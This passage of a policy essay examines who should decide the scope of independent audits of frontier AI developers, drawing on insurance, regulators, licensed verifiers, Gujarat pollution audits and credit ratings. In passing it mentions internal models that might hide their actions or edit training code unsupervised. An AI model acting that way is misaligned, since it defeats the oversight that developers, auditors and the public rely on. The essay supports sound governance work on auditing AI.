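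The specialist subcontractors that Brundage and colleagues propose would add narrow expertise, but they wouldn't give the auditor any authority to speak for the public. While choosing a test is mostly a matter of technical skill, choosing the criteria partly means deciding how much danger is acceptable, and people outside the audit firm have no particular reason to accept its view on that.

### Insurers, investors and customers

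In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the inspection bodies called TÜV. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses this history to argue that AI needs trusted inspectors before its first disaster. An association that insures the boilers it inspects has a good reason to inspect the right things, because it pays for the accidents its inspections fail to prevent.

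An insurer of AI accidents could refuse to cover a developer until an auditor had examined what the developer's internal model can do to the training code, and could charge less if the results were good. Koivula and Tlaie hope that lower premiums will encourage developers to get thorough assessments. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require audits of the AI systems that governments buy. Investors could also ask for an audit before they put in money.

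But an insurer has a financial interest in preventing only the losses it would have to pay for. If a policy pays at most $100 million, and an accident with a one in a thousand chance of happening would do $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is $10 million but the insurer's expected payment is only $100,000. An audit that cost $1 million and removed the risk entirely would be worth ten times its price to society, but the insurer would expect to lose money by paying for it.

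Customers don't bear the whole risk of AI. Someone who buys a building usually wants strict fire codes, because the building might burn down. But in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Scholl thinks some AI buyers might prefer a developer with minimal checks, taking this as a sign that it is concentrating on features.

Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI risks are hard to insure because they are systemic and global, and they call for laws that make developers liable for harm. Liability should work for damage that a company can pay for, but not for a catastrophe that bankrupts both the developer and its insurer. There is a good case for letting insurers and customers add questions to an audit, but if they decided its scope, the largest dangers would be among the most likely to be left out.

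### Who could sign for the public

Under the older American rule for agreed-upon procedures, the named users accept the tests as sufficient for their own purposes. The people at risk from a frontier developer include millions who have no contract with it, and no practitioner could get agreement from each of them. But the rule allows a practitioner who can't speak to every user to compare the tests with the users' written requirements, or to discuss the tests with suitable representatives.

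A regulator could be one of the named users. For example, it could agree to have a practitioner compare the models on a company's servers with the list the company gave the state and report every difference. New York City did something similar for job applicants when it prescribed the formula for bias audits. A regulator has legal authority to act for the public, and it can demand different tests the following year if the findings worry it.

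The regulator, though, would be accepting the tests only for its own purposes, which may differ from the public's. If it agreed to weak tests because its staff didn't understand the models or wanted to please the industry, the public would have no way to refuse them.

Publishing the proposed tests for comment would help, particularly if the regulator had to answer objections in writing. The regulator could also ask consumer groups, trade unions or hospital associations to sign as additional users, though each would represent only part of the public and somebody would have to choose them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than people. If a group refused to sign, its refusal would at least give the public some warning of such flaws.

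A regulator can agree procedures with an auditor on the public's behalf when the question is factual, such as whether a model is missing from a list. When the question requires judgement, such as whether an internal model is safe enough to keep editing training code, the regulator would do better to set criteria and have an auditor choose the tests and reach a conclusion.

### An auditor of auditors

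The PCAOB decides which firms may audit listed American companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, which they hope could adapt as quickly as the private sector. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

Such a board would decide what every audit must include and penalise auditors who left something out. For instance, it might require auditors to cover any model that can change training code, then review a sample of completed audits to see whether they had. It would rarely set the scope of a particular audit.

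A board also needs staff who understand frontier AI, and many of the people who do already work for developers or evaluators. If the board hires them, they might write rules that suit their former colleagues. Penalties can also be too small or come too late. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000, and that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few would remain. A board that oversaw only a handful of AI evaluators would probably be even more reluctant to close one.

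As a partial answer, Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of the quality of audits and auditors. This could expose careless auditors before an accident does, and a developer would gain little from hiring a firm known to be careless.

### Government and licensed verifiers

A government can compel a company to open its records, and voters can hold it responsible for what it chose to examine. In California's approach, companies design their own risk practices and public bodies verify their claims. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others defends this approach as a way to act under uncertainty. It argues that the state should first generate better evidence, because early detailed rules might entrench bad policy and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. But a verifier may confirm that a company kept its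 promises without having any standard for judging the promises themselves.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, whereas bank inspectors answer to a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't make them leave.

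If government inspects developers directly, its agencies may struggle to hire people whom AI companies also want, and a new administration can change what the inspectors look for. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described an alternative in 2023, and the AI governance nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar one. As Scholl summarises the idea, the government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes and licenses private organisations to certify developers against them. A developer that opts in gets partial protection from legal liability. An organisation that fails to ensure its clients meet the standards can lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark would also let the organisation impose meaningful penalties on a developer without dropping it as a client. Fathom's version doesn't include this power. California's SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme of roughly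 this kind.

Under a system of independent verifiers, an elected government decides what counts as safe and specialists decide how to test for it. The verifiers would compete for clients, so one that found a quicker way to detect whether an internal model hides its actions could win business. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that independent verifiers could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics.

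Scholl doubts that verifiers would be insulated from politics or that competition among them would work well. He points out that vaccines are safe, but the facts haven't protected them from politics. He also argues that when developers choose and pay the verifier, the successful verifiers will be the ones that meet the government's minimum as quickly and cheaply as possible. A verifier that spent three extra weeks on the internal model would lose customers to one that didn't, and a careless verifier would be unlikely to lose its licence until something went visibly wrong.

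Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is meant to improve testing. These two goals seem easier to reconcile than he suggests. A public body could assign verifiers at random and pay more to those whose results another team reproduced. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy rather than on convenience for the developer. A group of economists and an Indian regulator have tried a very similar scheme.

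### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to commission a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits and reported to the regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

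Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of the plants to new rules, and the rest carried on as before, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the research.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants and paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

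Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, they reported 93% of plants as compliant, but repeat readings showed that only 41% were. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

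Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. But the new rules did not end false reporting. For particulate matter, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

The researchers changed assignment, pay and checking together, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another, because repeat checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to be rehired, and random assignment would do little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise the timing.

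The most useful lesson for AI is that ordinary independence rules did not prevent large-scale misreporting in Gujarat while the plants chose and paid their auditors. Gujarat already had certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on such rules while letting the developer choose and pay the auditor. American law has the same gap for financial audits. Duflo and colleagues note that when Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

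Gujarat's repeat checks would be harder to copy in AI audits. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable number, and an evaluator can rerun a hacking test or recount the signatures in a set of files. But if two evaluators disagree about whether the internal model is safe enough to edit training code, repeating the evaluation can't settle it. Paying auditors to agree with a checker might only teach them to guess what the checker will think. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the first year and hundreds of plants, whereas there are so few frontier developers and evaluators that the same ones would soon be paired again, whoever made the assignments.

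The regulator's powers mattered too. It could cut off a plant's electricity and reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which probably explains why those plants cut their pollution the most. An accurate audit of an AI developer might change little if nobody acted on it.

The experiment also did not change the scope of the audits. Regulations fixed which pollutants the auditors measured and how they reported them. The results are therefore strong evidence that, at least in that setting, it matters who selects, pays and checks an auditor, but only indirect evidence about who should decide what the auditor examines.

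### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. According to Scholl, if an employee at one agency doubted that a bundle deserved AAA, the safest grade, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. Government certification of the agencies did not protect investors. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for careless ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival.

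Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. Griffin and Tang found that, at one rating agency, the internal surveillance team judged complex loan securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in rating methods alone would not easily explain that pattern, though neither study was a randomised experiment.

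Credit ratings resemble AI audits more closely than smoke measurements do, because a rating is also a judgement about rare future losses, and an agency can be wrong for years before anyone can prove it. The comparison is weaker on payment, since METR takes no money from developers. But evaluators need access, and a developer can reward a convenient evaluator by inviting it back. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack for no fee, their worry about discouraging future invitations still affected how they drafted and redacted their report.

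In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies under which banks had to pay for ratings upfront, so an agency no longer had to please the bank to collect its fee. A comparable rule for AI would require developers to grant auditors access for a fixed period before knowing the findings, with no right to withdraw it once they learned them.

### Money and people

Evaluators can refuse developers' money only if they have another source. Philanthropy has provided some funding, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small. They also note that many assessors are small organisations that could easily become dependent on the companies they evaluate. METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising. It refuses donations even from employees of frontier developers, and a small part of its income comes from a contract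 with the EU's AI Office.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay the assessors, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The spending figures they used in 2025 ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. If a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, even the smallest contribution would pay for about ten audits a year.

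An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, rotate them between companies, and give them a protected way to report interference. However, Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding, so the developers' own industry body would help set up the organisation that selects their assessors. Unless contributions were required by law, a company that disliked its assessor could also stop paying.

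More funding would not immediately produce more experts. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that METR has six people inside Anthropic and that Apollo's team at OpenAI also has six. Teams of that size at all six companies that signed the White House Accord would require 36 people, not counting anyone to repeat their work or replace them when they rotated out. The Frontier Model Forum says there is still a shortage of people with both deep knowledge of a field such as biology and the skill to bring out a model's full abilities. AI tools may eventually ease the shortage, though the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack found their AI tools unreliable.

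The supply of evaluators is growing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, and Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialties. But if a law required very broad audits now, they would probably be shallow. A public body could start with a short list of compulsory subjects and lengthen it as evaluators hired and trained more people.

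### Dividing the decisions

Each candidate is well suited to some of these decisions and badly suited to others, so it may be better to divide the decisions among them. For example, a public body might set the minimum subject matter and criteria, while the auditor chooses the tests and may widen the scope, and the developer may object only on stated security grounds.

| Decision | Who makes it | What limits it |
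|---|---|---|
| **Subject matter** | The public body sets a minimum, and the auditor may add to it. | The auditor gives reasons for each addition. |
| **Criteria** | The public body sets a minimum. | The developer's own policy can add stricter criteria but not replace the minimum. |
| **Period** | The public body | The auditor may look further back if the evidence points there. |
| **Procedures** | The auditor | A standard-setter reviews a sample of finished audits. |
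| **Access** | The auditor asks for what it needs. | The developer may object on stated security grounds. |
| **Publication** | The auditor | The report discloses each objection and how it affected the conclusion. |

For the internal model, the public body might require every audit to cover models that can change training code, and set the criterion that the developer can reconstruct each change. The auditor might then sample the changes, find a week of logs missing, and ask to examine a second model that ran on the same servers. The developer might object that the second model can find unknown software flaws and that the auditor's laptops aren't secure enough. Because the objection is specific, the auditor could resolve it by using the developer's machines. If the developer still refused, the auditor would disclose the refusal and qualify its conclusion, or decline to give one.

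A version of the disclosure rule already applies at Anthropic, where METR may publicly dispute redactions. Under this division, Facebook could not have excluded the companies it had bought just by pointing to the wording of an order. If OpenAI refused Apollo a second training run, it would have to give a security reason that readers could weigh.

The scheme would probably fail if developers still chose their auditors. An auditor that the client could replace the following year would rarely use its power to widen the scope beyond the public body's minimum. Evidence from Gujarat and credit ratings suggests that the public body, or a fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose, should also select and pay the auditor.

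Developers could also stretch the meaning of "security" to present trade secrets as security risks, since almost any detail about a frontier model might help an attacker. Someone with the right expertise and clearance would have to rule on disputed objections before the audit ended. If the auditor reported that a company had withheld its new hacking model, rivals and spies would learn that the model exists. In such cases the auditor might have to give the details to the regulator and tell the public only that it could not examine something important.

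The public body might choose its minimum badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology says, for example, that the scope of New York City's hiring law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Political pressure could shorten the list, and the list would omit any danger that nobody had foreseen. An auditor who discovered such a danger could widen the scope, but might have no suitable criteria for assessing the danger. The auditor could still report the facts without a conclusion, as a practitioner does in an agreed-upon procedures engagement, and the public body could write criteria in time for the next audit.

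Legal protection could also undermine the division. If a certificate shields a developer from lawsuits, as in Fathom's plan, the developer benefits most from the narrowest audit that earns the certificate. A legislature could prevent this by limiting the protection to what the auditor examined. A developer that kept a second model from the auditor would then remain fully liable for any harm that model caused.
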